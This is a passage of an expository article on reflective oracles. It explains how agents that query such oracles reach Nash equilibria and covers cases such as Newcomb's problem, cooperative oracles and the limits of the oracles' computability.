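With more than two possible outputs, the proof must also ensure that each machine's cutoffs add up to 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* does this by making eval(M) a probability distribution over the outputs. In rock-paper-scissors, a machine that halts and outputs rock gets the distribution that puts probability 1 on rock, and the other rules are unchanged.

The proof now also requires the revised eval(M) to be a probability distribution, which it always is because it is an average of distributions. Suppose a machine flips a fair coin, plays rock on heads and loops on tails. If the fixed point assigns the loop probabilities of 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, the machine's own distribution is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The set of distributions over finitely many outputs is compact and convex, so the theorem still applies. When symbols have types, eval(M)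 contains one distribution for each type, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

### The proof does not find an oracle

Applying the rules repeatedly does not generally lead to a fixed point. If query(L, 1/2) starts at 0 and eval(L) at 1, the pair cycles through (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and never approaches (1/2, 1/2). Glicksberg's argument shows that near-solutions cluster somewhere, but it gives no procedure for finding where.

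Leike and colleagues call the 2015 proof non-constructive and note that it uses the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, the proof did not even make clear whether the completed probabilities had a place in the arithmetic hierarchy, a standard ranking of uncomputable problems by difficulty. Fallenstein and colleagues can find the answers for some finite sets of queries by solving a game. For the full set, Leike and colleagues later gave a search whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle, but they rely on the existence theorem to show that the search never runs out of options.

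## How agents using the oracle play Nash equilibria

A program can choose the better of two actions by making one query to a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues design an agent that does this, put several such agents in one world, and prove that their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium follows from the requirement that the oracle answer correctly, not from any game theory in the agents' code.

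### An agent that makes one query

Fallenstein and colleagues model the agent's environment as a "world program", which may flip coins and call the same oracle as the agent. In their first example, the agent receives $20 if it outputs 0 and $15 if it outputs 1. A utility function assigns each outcome a rational number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for $20 and 0.75 for $15. Utilities outside this range can be rescaled to fit it without changing which action is best.

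Write u(a) for the utility the agent gets from action a. The difference u(1) − u(0) lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result gives a probability. A machine called E works out both utilities and outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

Otherwise it outputs 0. The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 if they are equally good. The agent only submits the query (E, 1/2) and outputs the answer. In the example, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle must answer 0, so the agent takes the $20.

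If the outcome of an action is partly random, E runs the world program once with each action and uses the utilities of the two outcomes. Its overall chance of outputting 1 then depends on the expected utilities in the same way. This also works for an agent that is unsure which world it is in, because the world program can start by drawing a hypothesis at random according to the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is 60% confident in the payoffs above and otherwise expects them to be swapped. Action 0 has expected utility 0.9 and action 1 has 0.85, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.475 and the agent still chooses action 0.

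The agent maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on this one query. The agent outputs the oracle's answer, so the three conditions for a correct answer are met exactly when the agent takes the better action, or either action in a tie.

The agent could instead estimate the utilities by running the world program many times. That works in the $20 example, but if the world contains a second agent that does the same, the two simulate each other forever. The agent with the oracle makes one oracle call and stops without running E, so other programs can safely run it.

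An agent with more than two actions finds the better of actions 0 and 1, compares the winner with action 2, and so on, using a version of E for each pair. With k actions, it makes k − 1 queries. If an agent in rock-paper-scissors is indifferent among its three actions, the oracle can pick rock or paper with probability 1/2 each, then pick scissors over the winner with probability 1/3, so that the agent plays each action with probability 1/3.

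### Changing only the agent's own output

E has to work out what would happen under each action, although the agent will take only one. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause and ignores what it is only evidence of. If the agent is a robot, E sets the output of the robot's decision-making component to 0 or 1 and leaves the rest of the world program unchanged, including any copies of the agent and any programs that have predicted it.

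Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows the effect of this choice. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent can take only an opaque box (action 0) or take both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000 (action 1). A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

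We can write the predictor into the world program as a separate call to the oracle on (E, 1/2). The predictor fills the opaque box if the answer is 0. E replaces the agent's output but not the predictor's call, so the opaque box has the same expected value under both actions, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. If utility is proportional to money, with $1,001,000 as the maximum, E outputs 1 with probability about 0.5005. Since this is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1 to both the agent and the predictor, so the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

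The most common objection to causal decision theory is that taking both boxes is the wrong choice, since people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The oracle does not settle the dispute, because it carries out whatever comparison E specifies. This E also makes two agents defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Several agents in one world

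Now suppose a world program F takes the actions of n agents and returns an outcome. Each agent i has its own utility function and a machine Eᵢ, which compares the outcomes of F when agent i's action is 1 and when it is 0. Eᵢ gets the other agents' actions by running their programs. Agent i outputs the oracle's answer to the query (Eᵢ, 1/2).

The code of E₁ contains the code of agent 2, which refers to E₂, which contains the code of agent 1. Kleene's recursion theorem allows this circular reference. It doesn't cause an endless loop because E₁ runs agent 2, but agent 2 only queries the oracle about E₂ instead of running it.

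This world defines a normal-form game in which each player's payoff for a combination of actions is that player's expected utility when F receives those actions. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i outputs 1. In their central theorem, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities are a Nash equilibrium of the game if and only if the oracle is reflective on the n queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).

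The proof uses the fact that a mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when it gives no probability to an action that is worse than another. So in an equilibrium, sᵢ must be 1 if action 1 is better for player i and 0 if action 0 is better, and it can take any value from 0 to 1 if they tie. Since sᵢ is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2), these are the same three conditions that a reflective oracle must meet for that query. Every player is therefore making a best reply exactly when the oracle meets these conditions for every Eᵢ.

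The theorem requires calls to the oracle to be independent. Suppose the oracle repeated its earlier answer whenever it received the same query. In matching pennies, Odd could submit Even's query, learn which side Even was playing, and choose the other. Odd would win every time, and Even would do better by flipping its own coin. With independent calls, Odd learns only what Even might have played.

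Any game with rational payoffs and two actions per player fits this framework, because F can return the list of actions. Since a reflective oracle always exists, every such game has a Nash equilibrium. This special case of Nash's theorem is unsurprising, because the proofs that reflective oracles and Nash equilibria exist use the same kind of fixed-point theorem.

Each equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle. To construct this oracle, we fix the answer to each query (Eᵢ, 1/2) at the equilibrium probability sᵢ. The existence theorem gives an oracle that keeps these answers and is reflective on every other query. It is also reflective on the fixed queries because the agents are in equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, different oracles produce different ones.

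Many reflective oracles lead to the same Nash equilibrium, because two oracles can agree about every player in a game and disagree about the truth-teller T. Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, slightly overstates the relationship by describing it as a one-to-one correspondence.

### Matching pennies with an oracle

Heads is action 1, tails is action 0, and the dollar has a utility of 1. Suppose Even plays heads with probability x and Odd plays heads with probability y. Even's expected utility is y from heads and 1 − y from tails, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. Odd's expected utility is 1 − x from heads and x from tails, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

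If y were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 to Even's query, so x would be 1. E₂ would then never output 1, so y would be 0, a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, x would be 0, so E₂ would always output 1 and y would be 1, also a contradiction. So y is 1/2. If x were not 1/2, y would be 0 or 1, so x is also 1/2.

In an uneven version of the game, Even still gets 1 for a match on heads but only 1/2 for a match on tails, and Odd still gets 1 for any mismatch. Even's expected payoff is still y for heads but is now (1 − y)/2 for tails, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3y)/4. This equals 1/2 when y = 1/3, and the same reasoning as before rules out every other value of y. E₂ has not changed, so x is still 1/2.

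| Game | E₁ outputs 1 with probability | E₂ outputs 1 with probability | Even plays heads | Odd plays heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | y | 1 − x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Uneven | (1 + 3y)/4 | 1 − x | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The change to Even's payoffs affects only Odd's behaviour. Odd now plays tails two thirds of the time, because Even gains less from matching on tails.

All the randomness in the agents' play comes from the oracle's answers. Neither agent's program flips a coin, and although E₁ and E₂ do, the agents never run them. Nobody has to calculate 1/3 in advance. If the oracle answered 1 to Odd's query with probability 0.4 instead, E₁ would output 1 with probability 0.55. The oracle would then have to make Even play heads every time, and Odd's correct reply would be to play tails every time, which contradicts the assumed probability of 0.4.

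As in classical game theory, a player who is indifferent between heads and tails has no incentive to mix them in exactly the equilibrium proportions. But the agents here output the oracle's answers, and the answers to both queries can be correct only if both players mix in those proportions. This explains which probabilities the agents end up with, but not how they would reach them.

### From queries to a game

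Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to find correct answers for some sets of queries by building a game and solving it. The set must be finite. It must also be closed, meaning its machines never make a query outside the set, and bounded, meaning no machine makes more than some fixed number of calls, B. The machine J, which repeats a query until the answer is 1, has no such limit.

A first attempt would use one player for each query (M, p) and take the player's action as the oracle's answer. Playing 0 would give the player utility p, and playing 1 would give utility equal to the probability that M outputs 1 when it receives the players' actions as answers to its queries. The player would then prefer 1 exactly when that probability was above p.

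This fails for the liar machine L, whose only query is about itself. If the player plays 1, L outputs 0 and the payoff is 0. Playing 0 gives a payoff of 1/2, so the player always plays 0. But if the oracle always answers 0, L always outputs 1, and the answer is wrong. The player's payoff for playing 1 has to depend on how the oracle usually answers, not on the action the player is considering. The machine D is also a problem because it makes the same query twice and needs two independent answers, but one player supplies only one action.

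The solution gives each query one main player, B copy players and B auxiliary players, so a game with n queries has n(2B + 1) players. The main player's probability of playing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering 1. The copy players supply separate answers for the machines to use, and the auxiliary players' payoffs force each copy to play 1 with the same probability as its main player.

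L is a single machine that makes a single call, so its game has three players:

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Main | For playing 0, 1/2. For playing 1, 1 if the copy plays 0 and 0 if the copy plays 1 |
| Copy | 1 for choosing the same action as the auxiliary player, otherwise 0 |
| Auxiliary | 1 for choosing the same action as the main player when the copy has chosen differently, otherwise 0 |

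Suppose the main player plays 1 with probability x and the copy plays 1 with probability y. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is (1 − x)y from playing 0 and x(1 − y) from playing 1, and the first minus the second is y − x. If y were greater than x, the auxiliary player would always play 0. The copy would match it, so y would be 0, which can't be greater than x. If y were less than x, both would always play 1, so y would be 1, which can't be less than x. So y must equal x in equilibrium.

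The main player then expects 1 − x from playing 1 and 1/2 from playing 0. If x were below 1/2, playing 1 would be better and x would have to be 1. If x were above 1/2, playing 0 would be better and x would have to be 0. So x is 1/2, and the oracle answers L's query with a fair coin flip, as before.

For D, which outputs 0 only if both answers are 1, the game has one main player, two copies and two auxiliary players. The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 0 if both copies play 1 and 1 otherwise, so its average payoff is 1 − x². Setting this equal to 1/2 gives x = 1/√2, as before. For any machine in a bounded set, the probability of outputting 1 is similarly a sum of terms, each a constant times some of the oracle's answer probabilities. In the main player's payoff, each term becomes a constant that it receives if the corresponding copies all play 1.

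This gives a simpler proof that correct answers exist for finite, closed and bounded sets of queries, because it needs only Nash's theorem for finite games. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can also find the answers, although the game can be much larger than the original problem. In matching pennies, E₁ and E₂ each run the world program twice, so each makes two calls about the other player. Turning these two queries back into a game produces one with 10 players.

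### In what sense players are not special

The machine E₁ works without a list of players and handles Odd as one more part of the world program. If we replace Odd with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, E₁ outputs 1 with probability 0.7, so Even plays heads. An agent built this way plays a best reply to a coin or to another agent. If every part of the world that makes a choice is an agent of this kind, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

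Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, argued on other grounds that facing rational opponents does not require a separate kind of reasoning. The philosopher Edward McClennen had said that it does, unlike games against nature. Gibbard replied with a deliberately far-fetched story about a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless enough to smoke. The higher the chance someone gives themselves of smoking, the more likely they are to have the gene. This person can face the same kind of tie between actions as in matching pennies, even without an opponent.

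A world program with one agent can reproduce this. Let smoking be action 1, and let the agent have the gene if a separate call on (E, 1/2) returns 1. Smoking has utility 1 without the gene and 0 with it, and not smoking has utility 0.75. If the agent smokes with probability x, smoking has expected utility 1 − x, so E outputs 1 with probability (1.25 − x)/2. The only consistent value of x is 1/4. The oracle randomises even though the world contains no other player, because the agent's choice is correlated with something the agent can't affect. Gibbard argued that this correlation is the source of the difficulty in games too.

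The agent still has to treat its own action as special, because E must know which part of the world program to replace to calculate u(0) and u(1). Fallenstein and colleagues assume that somebody has already specified this. The theorem about several agents also assumes that they all have the same accurate world program, including each other's code, so they don't have to learn how the others behave, as players in a repeated game might. All of them must also use the same oracle, so the theory has to assume a shared oracle instead of a list of players.

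### Self-ratification

Self-ratification, the test that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard used to defend mixed equilibria, comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) formally defines an act *a* as ratifiable if no other act has higher expected utility under the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it had chosen *a*.

A standard example is Death in Damascus. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man can spend midnight in Damascus or Aleppo and will survive if Death is in the other city. Death is good at predicting his choice, so choosing either city is evidence that he should have chosen the other. Neither choice is ratifiable, but flipping a coin is, as long as Death can't predict how it lands.

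For an agent with an oracle, this problem has the same structure as the liar machine L. Let Aleppo be action 1, and let Death choose a city by making a separate oracle call on the man's query, (E, 1/2). If the man goes to Aleppo with probability x, so does Death. The man then survives with probability 1 − x if he goes to Aleppo and x if he stays in Damascus, so E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. Since x is the probability that the oracle answers 1 about E, this is the same relation as for L. The man must therefore go to Aleppo with probability 1/2, and he survives half the time.

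Fallenstein and colleagues say only that the oracle's conditions are "similar to" self-ratification. Joyce and Gibbard's agent treats its choice as evidence and revises its beliefs before comparing actions again. The agent with the oracle does not revise its beliefs. E compares the actions in a world where the other programs already respond to the agent's true probabilities, and an oracle answer that gave the agent a reason to switch would be incorrect.

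Philosophers also disagree about whether regret matters after the coin lands. Suppose the coin sends the man to Aleppo, a choice that would not be ratifiable by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius thinks any regret the man then feels counts against the rationality of going, and Joyce disagrees. If the man uses an oracle and knows its answer probabilities, learning where he is going gives him no new reason for regret. Death's call to the oracle is independent of his, so Death is still equally likely to be in either city.

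The indifference of players in a mixed equilibrium also troubled Gibbard. Since a player would do equally well with any action in the mixture, he thought it strange to require a rational player to choose one exact mixture. He suggested that the players might not be randomising at all, and that each could choose a definite action as long as the other was suitably unsure which. With the oracle, the agents do randomise, but they don't have to choose the probabilities.

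Gibbard connected this to an argument that David Lewis and Jane Richardson made in 1966, two decades before Binmore's. In Gibbard's version, two robots that can read each other's programs play ampeh, a Ghanaian jumping game much like matching pennies, and at least one must fail to predict the other in time. True randomness seemed to make sufficiently rational players possible, but the puzzle about mixtures made Gibbard suspect that this was "too good to be true".

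Halpern uses Kakutani's theorem, as in the proof that Nash equilibria exist, to prove that a ratifiable act always exists under two conditions. Randomising must carry no penalty, and it must not be evidence about the world beyond what the individual actions would show. The second condition fails if, for example, a predictor puts $1,000 in a red box when it expects the agent to choose the blue box or randomise, and in the blue box when it expects the agent to choose red. An agent who chooses red should have chosen blue, and one who chooses blue or randomises should have chosen red, so no act is ratifiable.

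No program with a reflective oracle can follow this predictor's rule exactly, because the agent's query would then have no correct answer, which would contradict the existence theorem. A program can only approximate the rule, for example by making 1,000 separate calls on the agent's query and putting the money in the blue box if every answer is red. If the agent chooses red with probability x, the money is in the blue box with probability x¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent is indifferent when this probability is 1/2, so it chooses red about 99.93% of the time, and half the time the predictor does not detect that the agent is randomising.

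## Which equilibrium the oracle selects, and what sharing one assumes

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle makes its players flip fair coins. Many games have several equilibria, and which one the players play depends on which reflective oracle they use.

### A game with three equilibria

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads (action 1) or tails (action 0), and both win a dollar if they match. Ann plays heads with probability x and Bob with probability y. Ann has the same payoffs as Even in matching pennies, so E₁ again outputs 1 with probability y. Bob also wants to match, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability x.

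If y is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1 to Ann's query, so x is 1, and then y must also be 1. If y is below 1/2, both are 0. If y is exactly 1/2, x must also be 1/2, because any other value would force y to 0 or 1. These are the game's three Nash equilibria, and for each one there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Ann and Bob always win in the first two but only half the time in the third.

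The definition of a reflective oracle does not require it to select the better equilibria. In the stag hunt, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. A hunter who goes after the stag gets 4 if the other does the same and 0 otherwise. A reflective oracle can lead both hunters to chase hares, although each would get more if both hunted the stag.

Game theorists sometimes discard fragile equilibria by supposing that each player occasionally acts at random. The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a May 2015 workshop where Jessica Taylor and five others adapted this test by adding a little noise to the oracle's answers. All three equilibria of Ann and Bob's game pass the test, as do those of the stag hunt.

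A single oracle can select different equilibria of the same game for different players. It answers questions about programs, so if Carol and Dan play Ann and Bob's game with differently written code, they may always play tails while Ann and Bob always play heads.

### Players with different oracles

If Ann has an oracle under which both players choose heads, and Bob has one under which both choose tails, they fail to match every time. Ann looks up Bob's probability of playing heads by binary search and finds that it is 1, so she plays heads, certain that they will match. Bob's search gives 0 for Ann, so he plays tails with the same certainty.

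Both oracles are fully reflective. Ann's oracle is right about what Bob's program would do if it consulted her oracle, but Bob consults a different one.

Using different oracles causes no problem in matching pennies, because they all give the same answers about the players. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy for one player is in equilibrium with every equilibrium strategy for the other. Different oracles can cause problems in games like Ann and Bob's, where the players reach an equilibrium only if they both aim for the same one.

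Classical game theory assumes that the players expect the same equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem assumes this implicitly, because it requires all the agents to use the same oracle, and that oracle determines which equilibrium they expect. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes a reflective oracle as one that "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other.

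### A shared oracle is not a shared coin

Suppose Ann and Bob want to spend an evening together. A film is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, a concert is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. They could flip a coin in public and go to the film on heads and the concert on tails, which gives each of them 1.5 on average. Neither can gain by deviating from this plan if the other follows it. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a private or public recommendation and can't gain by ignoring it if the others follow theirs.

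Agents with a reflective oracle can't reach this outcome. Both always go to the film, both always go to the concert, or they randomize independently. In the mixed equilibrium, Ann chooses the film with probability 2/3 and Bob with probability 1/3, and each has an average payoff of only 2/3. They can't use the oracle as a shared coin. If both ask it about the liar machine L, each receives a fair coin flip, but separate calls are independent, so their answers agree only half the time.

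The participants in the 2015 workshop tried to correlate the answers by drawing one complete list of fixed answers at random for everyone to use, but this did not produce correlated equilibria. In the game with heads and tails, the method allows a distribution in which Ann and Bob always play opposite sides, with a fair coin deciding who plays heads. Ann's comparison machine uses only the overall probability that Bob plays heads, which is one half, so it computes a tie between her two actions. Bob's does the same for his. Both players' choices therefore count as optimal, even though they never win. If Ann took into account what her own answer revealed about Bob's, she would switch.

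Taylor later made that correction in *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*. Each answer must now be the best action conditional on that answer being given. For example, if Ann's answer is heads, then heads must be her best reply to what Bob does when she gets that answer. Taylor proved that distributions over answers meeting this condition always exist and that they correspond exactly to correlated equilibria. Any mixture of two such distributions also meets the condition. Ordinary reflective oracles lack this property, since the truth-teller machine T allows answer probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 but nothing in between.

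The construction covers only a finite set of machines that provably halt, and no machine may ask a question that depends on its own answer, which rules out the liar paradox. In a follow-up, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, Taylor showed that the set of acceptable distributions is convex and has a closed graph as the payoffs vary. Players might therefore be able to reason about how their choice of strategy affects the equilibrium.

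### Identical agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a simple version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Each player therefore gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

When two agents with identical code play this game, with cooperation as action 1, cooperating lowers an agent's utility by 1 whatever the other agent does. Rescaling the payoffs to fit between 0 and 1 makes this loss 1/3, so E outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. This is below 1/2, so every reflective oracle must always answer 0, and both agents defect with certainty. Their shared code makes no difference, because E changes one agent's output and holds the other's fixed.

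One response is to blame the decision theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contrasts this causal reasoning with evidential reasoning, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's. Such an agent expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates. A causal decision theorist replies that the agent's choice can't change the twin's, and that defecting yields 1 more whatever the twin does. On both views, the oracle's answers only describe what the programs do.

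But the oracle answers each agent's call independently, so if an agent already knows the exact probability that its twin will cooperate, its own action provides no further evidence about the twin's. The *MIRIx Stanford report* points out that every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is therefore also an equilibrium for evidential reasoners. Changing the decision theory leads to cooperation only if the agent is also unsure what its twin will do.

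The workshop's definition of an evidential equilibrium allowed mutual cooperation, but it also allowed far too many other outcomes. It assigned a tiny probability to the actions that players avoid, and it could pair each of those actions with whatever reply made it look bad. A commenter pointed this out, and the report's author proposed a new definition, then decided it was wrong too.

### Programs written to cooperate

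Other programs can cooperate using the same oracle. Suppose each player cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent, so some reflective oracles make the two players always cooperate and others make them always defect. We can either write programs that rule out the bad outcomes or choose an oracle that avoids them.

NicerBot takes the first approach. It cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to, say by one percentage point, up to 100%. Two copies can't both cooperate more often than each other, so the only consistent outcome is that both always cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, NicerBot cooperates only 1% of the time.

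*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* points out that NicerBot isn't a best reply to itself, since an opponent who cooperates 99% of the time still gets full cooperation and earns 2 − 0.99 = 1.01 instead of 1. NicerBot is also hard to generalize and doesn't look like the product of any general decision theory. The post proposes a different framework, in which a player receives a prediction of the opponent's move, the opponent's prediction of the player's move, and so on. A program that copies the first prediction cooperates with itself and can't be exploited. The post leaves the connection to reflective oracles for future work, and a commenter objected that real agents would have to generate these predictions themselves.

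*Reflective oracles and superationality* describes a more general program designed to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning those where no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. The program uses the oracle to estimate both players' probabilities. If a slight shift in these would benefit both players, it sometimes plays its part of the shift, and otherwise it acts as estimated. An estimate that allows such a shift can't be right, because the program would deviate from it. Two copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore reach a very nearly Pareto-optimal outcome.

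This program cooperates even with an opponent who always defects, because every other outcome against that opponent is worse for both players than some alternative. The post fixes this by having the program defect whenever it would otherwise get less than it can guarantee for itself. A program can also require a larger share, but two programs that require too much defect against each other.

The program can also get stuck in the stag hunt. If both hunters chase hares, a slightly higher chance of hunting the stag makes both worse off, so the program keeps chasing hares. Another version could raise its chance of hunting the stag to 3/4 to encourage the other hunter to follow, but against someone who always hunts hares, it would average 3/4 instead of 3. In some other games, players who randomize independently can't reach the best outcomes, and the post's final version of the program needs a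 shared source of randomness.

### Cooperative oracles

The second approach keeps the programs and chooses among the oracles. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) introduced this idea, which Garrabrant developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that picks a Pareto-optimal outcome from those consistent with the players' programs. If two players each match the other's probability of cooperating, it makes both cooperate with certainty. The identical agents who maximise expected utility still defect, because mutual defection is the only outcome consistent with their programs.

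The second post in the series, *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, gives each player a set of acceptable outcomes, in which that player doesn't feel exploited. Whatever the others do, the player must have some acceptable response, and the acceptable responses must satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem then guarantees at least one outcome that everyone accepts. To find a Pareto-optimal one, we can keep those that are best for player 1, then the best of those for player 2, and so on.

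In one of the post's examples, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants to cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, so that it gets 1.1 and the other gets 0.8. A player who gets less than 1.1 accepts the outcome only if the other player's payoff is below 0.8 by at least a tenth of the first player's shortfall. These demands conflict, but the players don't end up in mutual defection. In the best outcome that both accept, each cooperates with probability 23/30 and gets about 0.77.

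The procedure does not always determine a single outcome. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other objects only to cooperating more often than its opponent. Then every probability of cooperation for the second player is acceptable and Pareto optimal, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

A larger problem is that the oracle has to serve all programs, and for every program with some goal there is another with the opposite goal. For example, if a bystander with no moves wants the two prisoners to do as badly as possible, any change that helps the prisoners hurts the bystander. Every outcome is then Pareto optimal, including mutual defection.

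*Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima* deals with bystanders by recording which players each player depends on. The method first chooses a Pareto-optimal outcome for a group whose members depend only on each other, then fixes that outcome and moves on to players who depend on that group. The prisoners don't depend on the bystander, so they cooperate. The post proves that this works for any finite number of players. With infinitely many players, there may be no first group, so the post uses limits of such outcomes instead.

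A commenter found a gap in this solution. Suppose the bystander must give a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ to one of the prisoners and can choose which. The prisoners' payoffs now depend on the bystander's choice, so the bystander's preferences count in full and mutual defection is acceptable again. The post's author agreed and said the group had not found a way to handle such cases.

Garrabrant stopped writing the series because a coauthor was preparing a formal paper, but a later reader could not find that paper. Another contributor extended the argument to full reflective oracles in 2018 but left out the proofs because they were long.

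*Distributed Cooperation* describes how players might find a Pareto-optimal outcome without being given a cooperative oracle. They divide the possible outcomes into small cells and take turns ruling out the ones they like least until one remains. The post proves that they never get stuck, but the last cell can be a bad choice because the method judges each cell by the payoffs at its centre. In a commenter's example, three players end up with 2, 2 and 3, although an outcome very near the centre of another cell would give them 100, 100 and 3. The centre itself gives 100, 100 and 2.9999999, which is slightly worse for the third player, so the chosen cell still counts as Pareto optimal. The author accepted the objection and aimed for a weaker guarantee, that no other outcome would make everyone better off by more than a small amount.

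Researchers have not settled how agents should use cooperative oracles. Wyeth (2025) suggested in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that an evidential agent playing against copies of itself would probably want one, but had not yet studied the idea. Garrabrant also left open what each player should count as fair.

### What could justify a shared oracle

Like any other reflective oracle, a cooperative oracle works only if all the players use the same one. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor call this assumption critical and say it is hard to see how to justify it. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how it stops, but it doesn't explain why two strangers would stop in the same place.

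Wyeth and colleagues offer some partial replies, the strongest of which concerns a single agent that predicts both its own actions and its surroundings. It makes sense for this agent to use one oracle for both, and the surroundings don't have to consult any oracle as long as some machine with the agent's oracle could reproduce their behaviour. This justifies using one oracle within an agent, but not sharing one between agents that developed separately.

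More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share an oracle. Culture explains some agreements of the kind that Ann and Bob need, such as which side of the road to drive on. But a reflective oracle also settles every game that nobody has played, and a common culture would have to lead its members to the same answers in those games too. The suggestion is more plausible for the parts of one mind, since whatever produced the mind could have given them all the same oracle. A designer could also give a group of separate programs the same oracle, but their agreement would then come from the designer's choice.

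## How close a reflective oracle comes to being computable

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities, but for at least one reflective oracle, a program can produce guesses that converge to them.

### Four levels of computability

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* uses four levels to classify functions. Each level includes everything on the levels above it in this table:

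| Level | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Give the exact value | Whether a whole number is prime |
| Estimable | Get as close to the value as we ask | 1/√2, the oracle's answer probability for the machine D |
| Approximable from below | Make guesses that never fall and converge to the value | The probability that a coin-flipping program outputs 1 |
| Limit computable | Make guesses that converge to the value | The probability that Solomonoff induction gives the next bit |

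We can approximate a coin-flipping program's chance of outputting 1 by running it for k steps on every sequence of k coin flips and adding up the probabilities of the sequences on which it has output 1. The total rises towards the true value as k grows. But a run that has produced nothing after a billion steps may still output 1 later, so we can't tell how far the total is below the true value.

Solomonoff induction calculates the probability of the next bit by dividing the probability of the string with that bit added by the probability of the string so far. Both probabilities can be approximated from below, but the approximations of their ratio can rise and fall. Kusum notes that these predictions are in general only limit computable.

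A program with a halting oracle can estimate any limit-computable value. To get within 1/100, it takes a guess and uses the oracle to check whether a search for a later guess more than 1/100 away would ever halt. If the search would never halt, the guess is close enough; otherwise, the program moves on to the next one. Since the guesses converge, the program eventually finds one that is close enough.

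Conversely, anything a program can calculate exactly with a halting oracle is limit computable. We can replace each of the oracle's answers with a guess, based on whether the program being asked about halts within k steps. The calculation asks only finitely many questions, so all these guesses are right once k is large enough.

### No program can calculate the answers

Suppose a program could estimate every answer probability of some reflective oracle to within 1/3. A machine C could then use the program to estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (C, 1/2), and output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. C flips no coins and makes no oracle calls, so it always gives the same output, and the oracle must answer (C, 1/2) with that output with probability 1. If the oracle always answers 1, the estimate is at least 2/3 and C outputs 0. If it always answers 0, the estimate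 is at most 1/3 and C outputs 1. The oracle is wrong in both cases, so no reflective oracle is estimable.

The liar machine L causes no such contradiction because the oracle answers its query with a random bit, which makes its output random. C instead calculates the probability that the oracle answers 1, which is the same on every run.

An ordinary program that flips coins can't imitate the oracle either. If such a program always halted and gave each answer with the right probability, we could run it on longer and longer sequences of coin flips until the halted runs had a total probability above 2/3. The share of runs that output 1 would then be within 1/3 of the oracle's probability of answering 1, which C makes impossible.

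The argument still works if C may query the oracle, as long as C's output is the same on every run. So even a program with a reflective oracle can't calculate that oracle's answer probabilities. It can estimate them by repeating a query and counting the answers, but this always leaves some chance of error. Suppose a machine makes the query about itself 1,001 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer. The oracle can answer each query with a fair coin flip, and the machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time.

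*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a variant that is computable because it answers only questions about machines that finish quickly. Calculating the oracle's answers must take longer than those machines are allowed to run, or C would make this oracle's answers wrong too.

### A search that converges to an oracle

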